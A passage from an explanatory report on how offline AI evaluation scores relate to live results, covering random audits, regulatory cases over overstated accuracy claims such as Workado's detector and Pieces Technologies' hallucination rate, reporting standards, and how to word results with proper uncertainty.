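| Wrong directions, classifier score alone | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Wrong directions, converted score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier alone was almost always wrong when comparing across tiers, and adding tier information corrected most of those errors. Within a tier, the conversion added little, and the 3.7-point gain could be due to chance. But developers at Meta mainly use the method to choose between training checkpoints or between prompts, which usually belong to the same tier. The moderate F1 of 66.7% is therefore a better guide to the method's practical value than the headline 81.1%.

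The predictions all existed before the live tests began, which is a strength, but Li and colleagues decided how to analyse them after seeing the outcomes. They recommend using the score to decide what to test first, not what to release. They also warn that engagement is not the same as users' welfare, since a person may come back because the first answer didn't help.

Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users, compared offline scores with live results for a support agent that answers questions about card deliveries. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to count failures such as not checking the delivery data. They then tested ten new versions live against an old one, measuring net promoter score, which is based on how likely customers say they are to recommend the service.

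The two versions with the largest offline improvements, which cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points, also had the largest live gains, of about 37 points. A version with almost no offline improvement had almost no live gain. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but do not give a coefficient.

Four of the judges agreed with the majority of three human analysts on only 73% to 89% of single replies, yet the average score still tracked the live results. But the original agent could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person, while later versions could look up deliveries and order new cards. The effects of such large changes are easier to predict than those of the small edits that developers make once an agent works well.

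The relationship between offline and live gains also seems to differ between products. Nubank's debt agent gained 40 points in the live measure while its offline failure rate fell by only 3.5 points. Its credit-limit agent gained 4.5 points, although two of its offline failure rates fell by 15 and 11 points. The judges checked for different failures in each product, so a company cannot use one agent's results to decide how large an offline gain another agent needs.

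### Random audits after the score replaces tests

Once a company ships high-scoring changes and drops low-scoring ones without live tests, it no longer measures the live effects of those decisions. It then has the same selective-labels problem as the bail courts, because it has live results only for changes with middling scores. Developers can also see which changes raise the judge's score, and may begin to produce ones that score well without helping users. The remaining live tests would show little sign of this, because the changes with the most inflated scores would ship without one.

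Schultzberg proposes audits, in which the company runs a live test on a random share of the changes it would otherwise have shipped on the score alone. The selection must be random because staff might otherwise choose the changes they doubted or were proud of. An audit need not delay a release, because the company can give the change to most users immediately and keep a small random group on the old version for comparison.

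In the chatbot example, changes that pass the rule should improve the live outcome by 0.38 points on average. If the audited changes fall well short of that, the score no longer predicts live results as it did. Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period and ships about 19 of them based on their scores. From the seventh period, score gains above two points brought smaller and smaller live benefits, and the largest gains did harm. The share of shipped changes that did not help rose to 31%, although the promised limit was 10%. Monitoring the ordinary live tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Auditing 40% of the shipped changes, about eight per period, detected it in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it began.

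Changes that the rule would drop need audits too, because otherwise nobody finds out which would have helped. Gupta and colleagues used their judges to discard unpromising versions, so their comparison contains no live results for those versions. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. A change that greatly helps a small group of users but barely changes total engagement could get a low score and never reach a live test.

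## How test results turn into overstated claims

People inside a company who use an offline score usually know how it was obtained, but customers, patients and newspaper readers often see only the number, in an advertisement or headline. In 2024 and 2025, American authorities acted against two companies over accuracy figures of this kind.

### A detector advertised as 98% accurate

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, offered a program for highlighting sentences that look machine-written. The company claimed on its website that the program was 98.3% accurate and had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, challenged these claims.

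According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built or trained the underlying model, or tested it on the marketing copy and other everyday text that its customers submitted. The model came from a Norwegian undergraduate thesis, Sivesind and Winje's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*. They trained their "academic" detectors on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. On other abstracts of the same kind, the model was right about 98% of the time.

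The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. Its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The two figures are compatible if the model rarely flagged human writing. Suppose they come from the same test and half of the texts were AI-written. If c is the share of human texts that the model classified correctly, then

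(53.2% + c) / 2 = 74.5%

and c is about 96%. A marketer who submitted AI-written copy and got a clean result would have learned little, because the model missed almost half of such text.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. The company must keep its test data, records of how it kept training and test data apart, its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected uses, and any evidence that contradicts its claims. Workado had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must file compliance reports. The order lasts 20 years and did not require a payment. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

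Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish its detectors' accuracy online. The FTC declined, saying the ban on unsupported claims gave enough protection. An earlier version of the order, described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), would have made Workado post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order does not require this, so customers may still see an accuracy figure without a way to look up the test behind it.

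### A hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises each patient's condition and treatment. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements their source does not support, such as that a patient received a drug they were never given. According to a September 2024 press release from the Texas Attorney General, Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, and at least four major Texas hospitals used its products. The Attorney General alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived the hospitals.

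Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also accused the Attorney General of misrepresenting the agreement in his press release. The agreement carries no financial penalty, but it requires Pieces to disclose more clearly how it describes its products' performance, and to tell customers and users how they should use the products and what harm could result.

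The Attorney General's press release did not give a corrected rate, so outsiders cannot tell from it how far off the advertised figure was, if at all. Even a correct figure would mean little without a definition of what Pieces was counting. If each summary contained 20 statements, one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries would mean 54 in the 5.4 million summaries Pieces said it had generated, while one per 100,000 statements would mean 1,080. To support either rate with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries or statements, respectively, without finding a severe hallucination, and be able to recognise every one they read.

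### Six ways a claim outgrows its evidence

Workado repeated the students' figure but left out the kind of text they had tested. The table shows this change and five others that make a claim stronger than the evidence for it.

| Change | What the evidence supports | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the name of the test | The detector classified 98% of research abstracts correctly. | The detector is 98% accurate. |
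| Replacing test items with decisions | The model answered 80% of medical exam questions correctly. | The model makes the right medical decision 80% of the time. |
| Turning "would have" into "does" | In a simulation on past cases, the algorithm would have cut crime by up to 24.7%. | The algorithm cuts crime by 24.7%. |
| Reporting only the best attempt | The best of 20 versions was right on 87 of 100 test cases. | The model is 87% accurate. |
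| Treating no observed failures as none possible | The agent deleted no backups in 1,000 test runs. | The agent does not delete backups. |
| Calling a system "validated" without saying for what | The score ranked patients by sepsis risk at four health systems that had tuned it. | The sepsis score is clinically validated. |

Readers who don't know what the test was tend to assume it resembled their own use. A marketer who reads "98% accurate", for example, is likely to assume the figure applies to marketing copy.

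An exam question supplies the facts, but the Oxford trial of medical chatbots showed that a medical decision also depends on what the patient mentions and what people do with the advice.

The overstated version drops "would have", which shows that the result depends on assumptions, such as those in the New York bail simulation about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. It also drops "up to", which presents the most favourable estimate as the expected one.

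Reporting only the best of several test scores overstates performance, even if each test was run properly. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which is right 80% of the time, and tests them on 100 cases. The standard error of each score is 4 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best score will be about 87% on average, although no version is better than the others. Trying 20 thresholds on one model has a smaller effect because many of the decisions stay the same, and choosing among thousands of trading rules has a larger effect.

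A clean test record only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. After n independent runs without a failure, that limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence. An agent that deleted no backups in 1,000 test runs could therefore still delete them in as many as 3 of every 1,000 uses.

"Validated" can mean anything from a good AUC on old records to a randomised trial showing improved survival. A hospital manager who reads "clinically validated" may think the sepsis alert saves lives, but the four-system study did not measure whether it does.

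Several of these changes can occur in one sentence. Suppose a developer reports that "at the best of five thresholds, the software flagged all 40 dangerous prescriptions that pharmacists had written for the test". A press officer might shorten this to "validated software catches every dangerous prescription". With no misses in 40 cases, the software could still miss about 7% of such prescriptions. That figure doesn't account for the choice of threshold or the difference between invented and real prescriptions.

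### How often researchers overstate results

Medical researchers call the overinterpretation of findings "spin", intentional or not. A systematic review published in 2023 looked for it in 152 studies from 2018 and 2019 that used machine learning to predict a diagnosis or the course of an illness. In their main text, 74 of 133 studies recommended clinical use of a model without testing it on data from outside the group used to develop it. Of the 71 abstracts that reported how well a model distinguished between patients, 53 gave no margin of error.

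Of the 152 studies in the review, 21 recommended a model for daily practice in their abstracts, and 20 of those 21 (95%) lacked external validation. Those 20 are only 13% of all the studies, so the 95% figure does not mean that almost all researchers in the field use their abstracts to recommend models that lack external validation.

Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, examined 62 studies of cancer models published in 2019. They judged that 35 (56%) used overly strong words, such as "excellent" or "optimal". That count depends on the reviewers' judgement, but it is easier to verify that the results in 15 studies did not match the analyses described in their methods sections. One of these studies had planned four models and reported only the "most robust", and another reported two of five planned algorithms.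 None of the 62 studies had an available protocol, so readers could not check what the researchers had originally planned.

Benchmarks for language models have similar gaps. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then recorded how each benchmark defined, tested and scored the ability it was supposed to measure.

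| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. On 46 papers that two experts coded, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at one of the conferences, so its findings may not apply to scores used in advertising.

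Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of maths problems, to show how people can draw broader claims from test scores. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths, but call for more clarity when people interpret the scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and some models may have seen the questions in training.

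More recently, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, looked at which evidence was missing from 275 publications on medical AI from 2017 to April 2026. Only 13 (4.7%) recorded workflow or process measures, and 20 (7.3%) explicitly compared groups of patients or considered equity. These percentages do not describe the whole field, because the selection rules favoured reviews, prospective studies, reports of deployment and economic evaluations. Xu and colleagues also note that many studies report accuracy equal to or better than human experts' but rely on past records and methods with a high risk of bias.

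### Who benefits from a strong claim

Branford and Kraft (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Trap* that researchers gain prestige and citations when their system leads a benchmark. A claim about "reasoning" or "diagnosis" is more likely to attract attention than a narrow claim about one dataset. Researchers who add a margin of error may also lose their lead over a rival.

Companies use high scores to sell products, so they have a reason to choose the most flattering way of getting them. Branford and Kraft cite an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company had "fudged" the results for its Llama 4 models "a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. A customer who downloaded one of those models could not expect it to match all the published scores. Branford and Kraft also criticise OpenAI for not disclosing that it had funded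 FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems, until it announced a model that did well on them. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Readers of the original announcement did not know they had a reason to ask whether OpenAI had kept this agreement, although none of this shows that it broke it.

Developers can also raise a score by spending more on computing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to achieve a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. A customer who pays for much less computing per question may get worse results. The paper reviews about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks, so it documents the criticisms well but does not measure how common each problem is.

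Some buyers benefit from a vendor's strong claims, which gives them less reason to question its figures. Two health systems, Children's Health and OSF HealthCare, took part in a $25 million investment in Pieces that the company announced about a week before its settlement. As investors, they stand to gain when the company sells more of its product. A manager who has already bought a system may also prefer a reassuring score to a trial that could show the purchase was a mistake. Benchmarks are also likely to play a large part in showing that high-risk systems meet the accuracy rules in the EU's AI Act.

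Journalists need results that readers can understand quickly, such as leaderboard rankings and exam scores. Branford and Kraft point to a 2023 Forbes article about GPT-4 beating 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar exam. Most people who take that exam are not yet lawyers, and passing it differs from advising a client. Reporters also rely on press releases, whose writers want attention too. In his press release about Pieces, the Texas Attorney General wrote that his investigation "found" deceptive claims, although the company had admitted nothing.

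### Declaring a system useless on weak evidence

Critics can overstate bad results in the same ways. The FTC had a strong case against Workado's 98% claim, but it exaggerated the detector's failure in an April 2025 press release. The release gave the detector's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content as 53%, and an official said that it "did no better than a coin toss". The 53% is the share of AI-written texts that the model recognised, and the release left out the overall accuracy of 74.5%. In its complaint, the FTC had compared the detector to a coin toss only for users who submit AI-written text. A coin toss would also flag half of all human writing as AI-written, while the earlier calculation suggests that the model flagged about 4%.

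An unsupported claim may still be true. The FTC charged that Workado's claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked evidence for it when it made the claim. Lack of evidence is a good reason to stop advertising a figure, but it does not establish the true figure. Branford and Kraft overlook this distinction when they argue that the lack of evidence for validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". A benchmark can measure the right thing even if its developers never showed that it does.

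A poor result may also come from a fault that developers can fix, such as the mismatch in image formats that spoiled the kidney model's first silent run. That result justified keeping the model away from patients, but not abandoning it.

Inconclusive results can be overstated too, as when the result of the Kenyan trial is shortened to "AI Consult does not help patients". If the tool really did reduce treatment failure by a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%, a trial of that size and design would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the reduction. A buyer should therefore not treat the result as proof that the tool has no benefit.

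## Standards and wording for reporting an evaluation

A developer can make stronger claims about a decision system as testing progresses. Testing usually starts with invented cases, where mistakes harm nobody, and may continue to live decisions.

### Six stages of testing

A synthetic test can include dangerous cases that are too rare to wait for. The next stage, a retrospective test on real cases, is most informative when the records come from later dates and from places that played no part in the system's development, because buyers will use the system elsewhere and in the future. Scores often fall at this point. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani, 2026) describes a heart disease model whose AUC was 0.89 on its developers' data and 0.83 on outside data. The AUC of a liver disease model fell from 0.816 to 0.793 in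 one outside group and to 0.746 in another, so one outside test does not establish how well a model will perform at the next site.

New records also let developers check calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as the system predicts. Suppose a model ranks patients well but predicts a 30% risk for a group in which 10% fall ill. Its AUC can still be high, but a hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% will treat the whole group, whose actual risk is half that threshold.

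Besides exposing faults in the live data, a silent run tells a hospital how many alarms a day to expect before staff receive any.

Small supervised use is the first stage at which the output affects a decision. A few trained staff see the output, and an experienced colleague checks each decision before it takes effect. Developers learn whether staff understand the output, how often they overrule it and how much of their time it takes. A small pilot can reveal problems like the one at Penda Health, where clinicians at first left many of AI Consult's warnings unresolved. Such a pilot cannot show a benefit, because it has few cases and usually no comparison group.

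A randomised live test measures how much the system changes outcomes. After release, monitoring tracks whether the cases, users or results are changing, and random audits independently check decisions that nobody would otherwise question.

### When to skip a stage

Developers can skip a stage if its result could not change what they do next, or if they cannot run it. They cannot test a chatbot silently through a whole conversation, because the customer's next message depends on the reply. A retrospective test is of little use for a new service with no records. An online shop can go straight to a randomised test of a reworded button, because a mistake would do little harm and the shop could reverse it within the hour, but a hospital should not do the same with drug doses.

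A randomised test may be impossible because the outcome is too rare. In Kenya, a test measuring hospitalisations and deaths would have needed more than 100,000 patients. It may also be impossible to keep the two groups separate. If a trading system moves the market price, it also affects the traders who don't use it. Other tests would be unethical. Researchers should not assign patients to a treatment they have good reason to think is worse, or jail people at random.

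Testers can often randomise something less drastic. In the bail trials, researchers randomised whether the judge saw a score, but the judge still decided each case. If several hospitals all want an alert, they can switch it on in random order and use those still waiting as the comparison group. Where none of this is feasible, researchers can use differences that already exist, such as those between lenient and strict judges. The result then depends on assumptions, which the report should state in the same sentence as the result.

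### Seven standards and the stages they cover

Most reporting standards are checklists for one stage of testing. Five of the seven in the table come from medicine. REFORMS covers any science that uses machine learning, and the seventh is guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on language model benchmarks.

| Standard | Stage covered | What it asks for that limits a claim |
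|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, 2026) | Synthetic tests and other automated benchmarks | The purpose of the test, the uncertainty of the result, and claims qualified to fit both |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Retrospective tests and silent runs of prediction models | The intended use, the source and dates of the data, how the test data differ from the development data, and confidence intervals |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Retrospective tests and silent runs of diagnostic systems | How the researchers established the correct diagnosis, where the data came from, and possible bias against groups of patients |
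| PROBAST+AI (2025) | The same studies as TRIPOD+AI | A reviewer's judgement of whether the methods could have biased the result |
| REFORMS (2024) | Mainly retrospective tests | The population the claim is about, and the settings where the authors do not expect it to hold |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small supervised use in clinics | The software version, how far users followed its advice, and any errors and harms |
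| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised live tests in medicine | The software version, how people used the output, and an analysis of its errors |

TRIPOD+AI lists 27 items for authors to report, while PROBAST+AI provides questions that help a reviewer find bias. An author can report all 27 items and still have run a biased study, for instance by giving the model an input recorded after the diagnosis. REFORMS comes closest to regulating what a paper claims, because authors who follow it must state where they expect their findings to fail.

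NIST published AI 800-2, which is voluntary guidance, as an initial public draft in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces the draft, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. The draft has three parts, on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The reporting part includes practices for statistical analysis, sharing data and making qualified claims.

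Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the practice on qualified claims and recommends extending it. The researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that agents often produced different results when they repeated the same task. They therefore recommend against presenting a single run as proof of a reliable ability. They also want claims to state whether a person will check the output, since 90% accuracy may be good enough for an assistant but not for an agent that acts alone.

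None of the seven standards was written specifically for silent runs or for monitoring after release. Guidance on live tests is less settled outside medicine. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method that organisations can use to design their own assessments of real-world effects. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces another draft, which is open for comment until 22 February. "Uplift" usually means how much better people perform a task with access to an AI system.

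Some guidance does not cover how to word results. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow it fully and still report that a model "makes the right decision 97% of the time".

### Whether authors comply

Authors often leave out many of the items on the checklists. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2022) examined 152 studies from 2018 and 2019. The median study reported 39% of the applicable items in the TRIPOD checklist, the predecessor of TRIPOD+AI.

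Randomised trials do better. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines*, found that the median trial among 65 met 90% of the CONSORT-AI requirements. Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, found that none of 41 trials met every requirement. The two findings are compatible because a trial can meet most requirements and still miss some.

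The missing 10% can matter a great deal. Martindale and colleagues found that authors often left out the algorithm's version, among other items. Without it, a hospital cannot tell whether the product on sale is the one that researchers tested. Authors reported using CONSORT-AI in only 10 of the 65 trials, and only three of the 52 journals that published them endorsed or required it. Journals could probably improve compliance by asking authors to submit the checklist with their paper.

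Developers of general AI systems have no single checklist to follow. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes how researchers extracted 730 items from 52 studies that recommend evaluation practices. The studies used "evaluation" to mean anything from a narrow performance test to an assessment of risks to society, and their advice differed accordingly.

### Starting from the claim

Evaluators often run a convenient test first and then decide what to claim from the score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with the claim and asking what evidence it would need. A score on graduate-level exam questions, for instance, may be enough for a claim about answering such questions, but a claim about general reasoning needs much more evidence.

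They first separate claims about something directly measurable, such as the number of repeat calls, from claims about an abstract ability, such as reasoning. They then use five kinds of validity to work out what evidence is missing. Psychologists have known three of these for decades, namely construct validity, external validity and criterion validity (which includes predictive validity). The other two are content validity, or whether the test covers all relevant parts of the task, and consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the score to make decisions.

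Suppose a company wants to claim that its software agent will reduce wrong refund decisions at an online shop. Working backwards, it needs:

- test cases that include the shop's common and difficult requests, with roughly realistic proportions of each
- a definition of a wrong decision that the shop accepts, and people to apply it without knowing who or what decided
- evidence from the shop itself, or a good reason to think that results from another shop carry over
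- a comparison with the decisions that staff make now

A test on 1,000 requests written by the company's employees would provide part of the first item and perhaps the second. The company can collect the rest of the evidence or make a narrower claim, such as that the agent applies a written refund policy correctly to clearly described cases. Working in this order lets the company find the gap before it pays for the test.

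Bean and colleagues give similar advice to people who build benchmarks. Their eight recommendations begin with defining what the benchmark should measure and end with justifying the claim that it measures this. They also advise developers to prepare for the possibility that models have seen the questions, and to analyse errors as well as count them.

### Wording for randomised trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people's performance, and examples of suitable wording. It recommends that a claim specify the people and task, the kind of access, the size of the effect with its interval, the alternative it was compared with, the period, and the limits beyond which more evidence is needed. A claim that cannot be written this way probably goes further than the study supports.

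The Kenyan trial of AI Consult fits with one adjustment:

> Among patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda Health's clinics between April and July 2025, giving officers access to AI Consult was estimated to multiply the odds of treatment failure within 14 days by 0.77 compared with no access (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Claims about other clinics or other models need further evidence.

This version replaces "caused" in the original template with "the estimated effect". "Caused" suits a clear result, but the interval here is consistent with no effect.

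The guidelines also distinguish the effect of offering a tool from the effect of using it. Suppose a shop offers the refund agent to a random half of its staff, and complaints in that half fall by 0.9 percentage points on average. If only 60% of those staff use the agent, and the offer changes nothing for the rest, the effect among users is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 points. A manager deciding whether to buy the agent should use the 0.9 figure, because some staff will ignore the agent after the purchase too. Authors should avoid writing "AI causes improvement in X" without stating which of these effects they mean, what exactly people had access to, and for how long.

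*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05, and grading evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of "significant" or not. The stricter threshold reduces false positives, but a trial needs about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines as a whole produces better research.

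### The strongest sentence for each kind of evidence

The table follows the invented refund agent through the stages of testing. All the figures are invented.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports | Sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test | The agent gave the managers' answer to 970 of 1,000 refund requests that our staff wrote for the test. | The agent makes the right decision 97% of the time. |
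| Retrospective test at new sites and later dates | The agent matched the staff's final decision on 91% of requests that two other shops received in 2025. | The agent decides better than staff. |
| Estimate of choices nobody made | If the records contain every reason behind the staff's decisions, the agent's choices would have cut refund costs by about 8%. | The agent cuts refund costs by 8%. |
| Silent run | For eight weeks, the agent's hidden answers matched the staff's decisions on 90% of incoming requests. | The agent prevents wrong refunds. |
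| Small supervised use | Staff accepted 340 of the agent's 400 suggestions, and supervisors found no serious error in the 400. | The agent is safe to use without supervision. |
| Randomised live test, clear result | At this shop from June to August, offering staff the agent cut complaints from 6.0% to 5.1% of requests (difference 0.9 points, 95% interval 0.3 to 1.5). | The agent reduces complaints at online shops. |
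| Randomised live test, unclear result | The estimated change in complaints was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to +0.5. | The agent makes no difference to complaints. |
| Monitoring with random audits | Reviewers judged 4% of randomly chosen decisions wrong this quarter, compared with 3% last quarter. | The agent is still better than the staff it replaced. |

The retrospective test uses the staff's decisions as labels, so it counts every disagreement as an error by the agent and cannot show that the agent is better than the staff. Monitoring cannot show this either once the shop has stopped using staff, because there are no new staff decisions to compare with the agent's.

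### The uncertainty of 970 out of 1,000

An observed share p from n independent cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 970 correct answers out of 1,000, that is

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0054

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 95.9% to 98.1%. This formula works badly when p is near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate, works better there and runs from 95.7% to 97.9%.

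The simple formula breaks down completely when there are no failures, because it gives an interval of zero width. Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For the 400 supervised decisions without a serious error, this gives a limit of 0.75%. The approximation is slightly too high when n is small. For ten cases it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

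Both calculations assume independent cases. If the 1,000 requests are 100 situations, each reworded ten times, and the agent treats all ten versions alike, the test has only 100 independent cases. The Wilson interval then widens to between 91.5% and 99.0%, and the limit after a test without failures rises from 0.3% to 3%. Both calculations also assume a single planned test, so they do not apply to the best of several attempts.

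The interval's meaning depends on which accuracy is being estimated. NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If only the 1,000 fixed requests matter, the only uncertainty is that the model may answer differently on another run. The intervals above are for the wider population, so they include the uncertainty from which requests the writers happened to produce.

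Neither the interval nor the 3/n rule covers a change of population. Suppose that 30% of real customers leave out important details, something the writers never did, and that the agent is right about only 70% of those requests. Its live accuracy is then

0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 70% = 88.9%

The 88.9% figure is far below the interval. Testing 10,000 requests of the original kind would narrow the interval to between 96.6% and 97.3%, no closer to 88.9%. The formulas account only for chance variation in sampling from one source of cases, so they give no information about any other source. Similarly, resisting every trick that test writers know about does not establish an upper limit on how often a new trick will work.

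### An announcement rewritten

The company behind the refund agent might announce its result like this:

> Our AI agent makes the right decision 97% of the time. In rigorous testing on 1,000 customer requests, it outperformed existing systems and never approved a fraudulent claim. It is validated and ready to take over refunds from your team.

The same test supports this version:

> Version 3.1 of our agent gave the correct answer to 970 of 1,000 refund requests that we wrote for a test (97.0%, 95% interval 95.7% to 97.9%). Four of our employees wrote the requests in February 2026. Half deserved a refund, which may differ from the proportion in your shop. Three of our support managers decided the correct answers by majority vote, using our standard refund policy and without seeing the agent's answers. We ran the test once, on 9 March 2026, and had not used the requests to build the agent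 or to choose this version. The agent wrongly refused 20 of the 500 deserved refunds and wrongly approved 10 of the other 500. It approved none of the 60 fraudulent requests, but with so few tested, it could still approve up to about 5% of similar ones. Our older rule-based software answered 940 of the same 1,000 requests correctly, 3.0 percentage points fewer (95% interval 1.5 to 4.5). We did not compare the agent with human staff. We have not tested the agent on real customers' requests or in live use, so we do not know how accurate it would be there, or whether it would save money or reduce complaints.

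The interval for the 3.0-point difference accounts for both systems having answered the same requests. It assumes that only the agent was right on 45 requests and only the older software was right on 15. Readers cannot calculate the interval from the two totals alone, so the company has to report it or release the results for each request.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases (2026)* argues for releasing results for each test item by default. Its team built a public archive of 10.7 million model responses to more than 160,000 test items. If a company released the refund requests it used to test a system, a shop owner could check whether they resemble the shop's own. Developers may later train models on published items, which would make repeating the test worthless, so the company could publish a random sample and keep the rest secret. *What information should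 AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, similarly recommends sharing enough about how evaluators ran a test for readers to interpret the results accurately.

Few customers will read three paragraphs, and an advertisement has room for one line. An 18-word summary can still describe the test without misleading readers: "Matched our managers' answers on 97% of 1,000 refund requests we wrote; not yet tested with real customers." The summary can link to the full version.

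### Is full live testing worth the time?

Developers can reasonably object that randomised tests are slow and expensive, and that the result may describe a model they no longer sell. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that AI systems change faster than traditional experiments can follow. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, and by the time its results appeared in 2026, much stronger models were available. If the system works, people also go without its benefits during the test.

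These objections do not excuse an inaccurate announcement. The longer version required no further tests, only records that the company should have kept anyway.

They carry more weight as reasons to release a system before a full trial, but how much depends on the system. A shop can run a randomised test for a few weeks at little cost and reverse a bad decision. A trial of a medical tool may take a year, but a harmful tool may stay in use for years if nobody measures its effects. Releasing a system with random audits is reasonable if the developer has good evidence from supervised use and mistakes do little harm. A fast-moving market is a poor reason to skip the trial if mistakes can kill people.

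Some findings also apply to later models. A more accurate model would not by itself get busy clinicians to read warnings or help the people in the Oxford trial who could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Researchers who replace the model can often reuse the outcome measures, follow-up system and agreements with clinics, so a second trial should cost less than the first.

A service with many users can also keep a randomised test running while the model changes. Suppose an online service handles 100,000 requests a month and always sends a random 5% of them to human staff, so that a comparison group is already in place when a new version of the agent arrives. Over three months, it can compare 15,000 requests handled by people with 285,000 handled by the current version. If complaints follow 6% of the requests that people handle, the service has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference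 if the agent's rate is 5.4% or 6.6%.

Small hospitals don't have those numbers. They can rerun the offline tests and the silent run after each update, and ask for a new trial when an update changes what staff see or do. Until then, they should report the earlier trial's result with the version number of the software tested.
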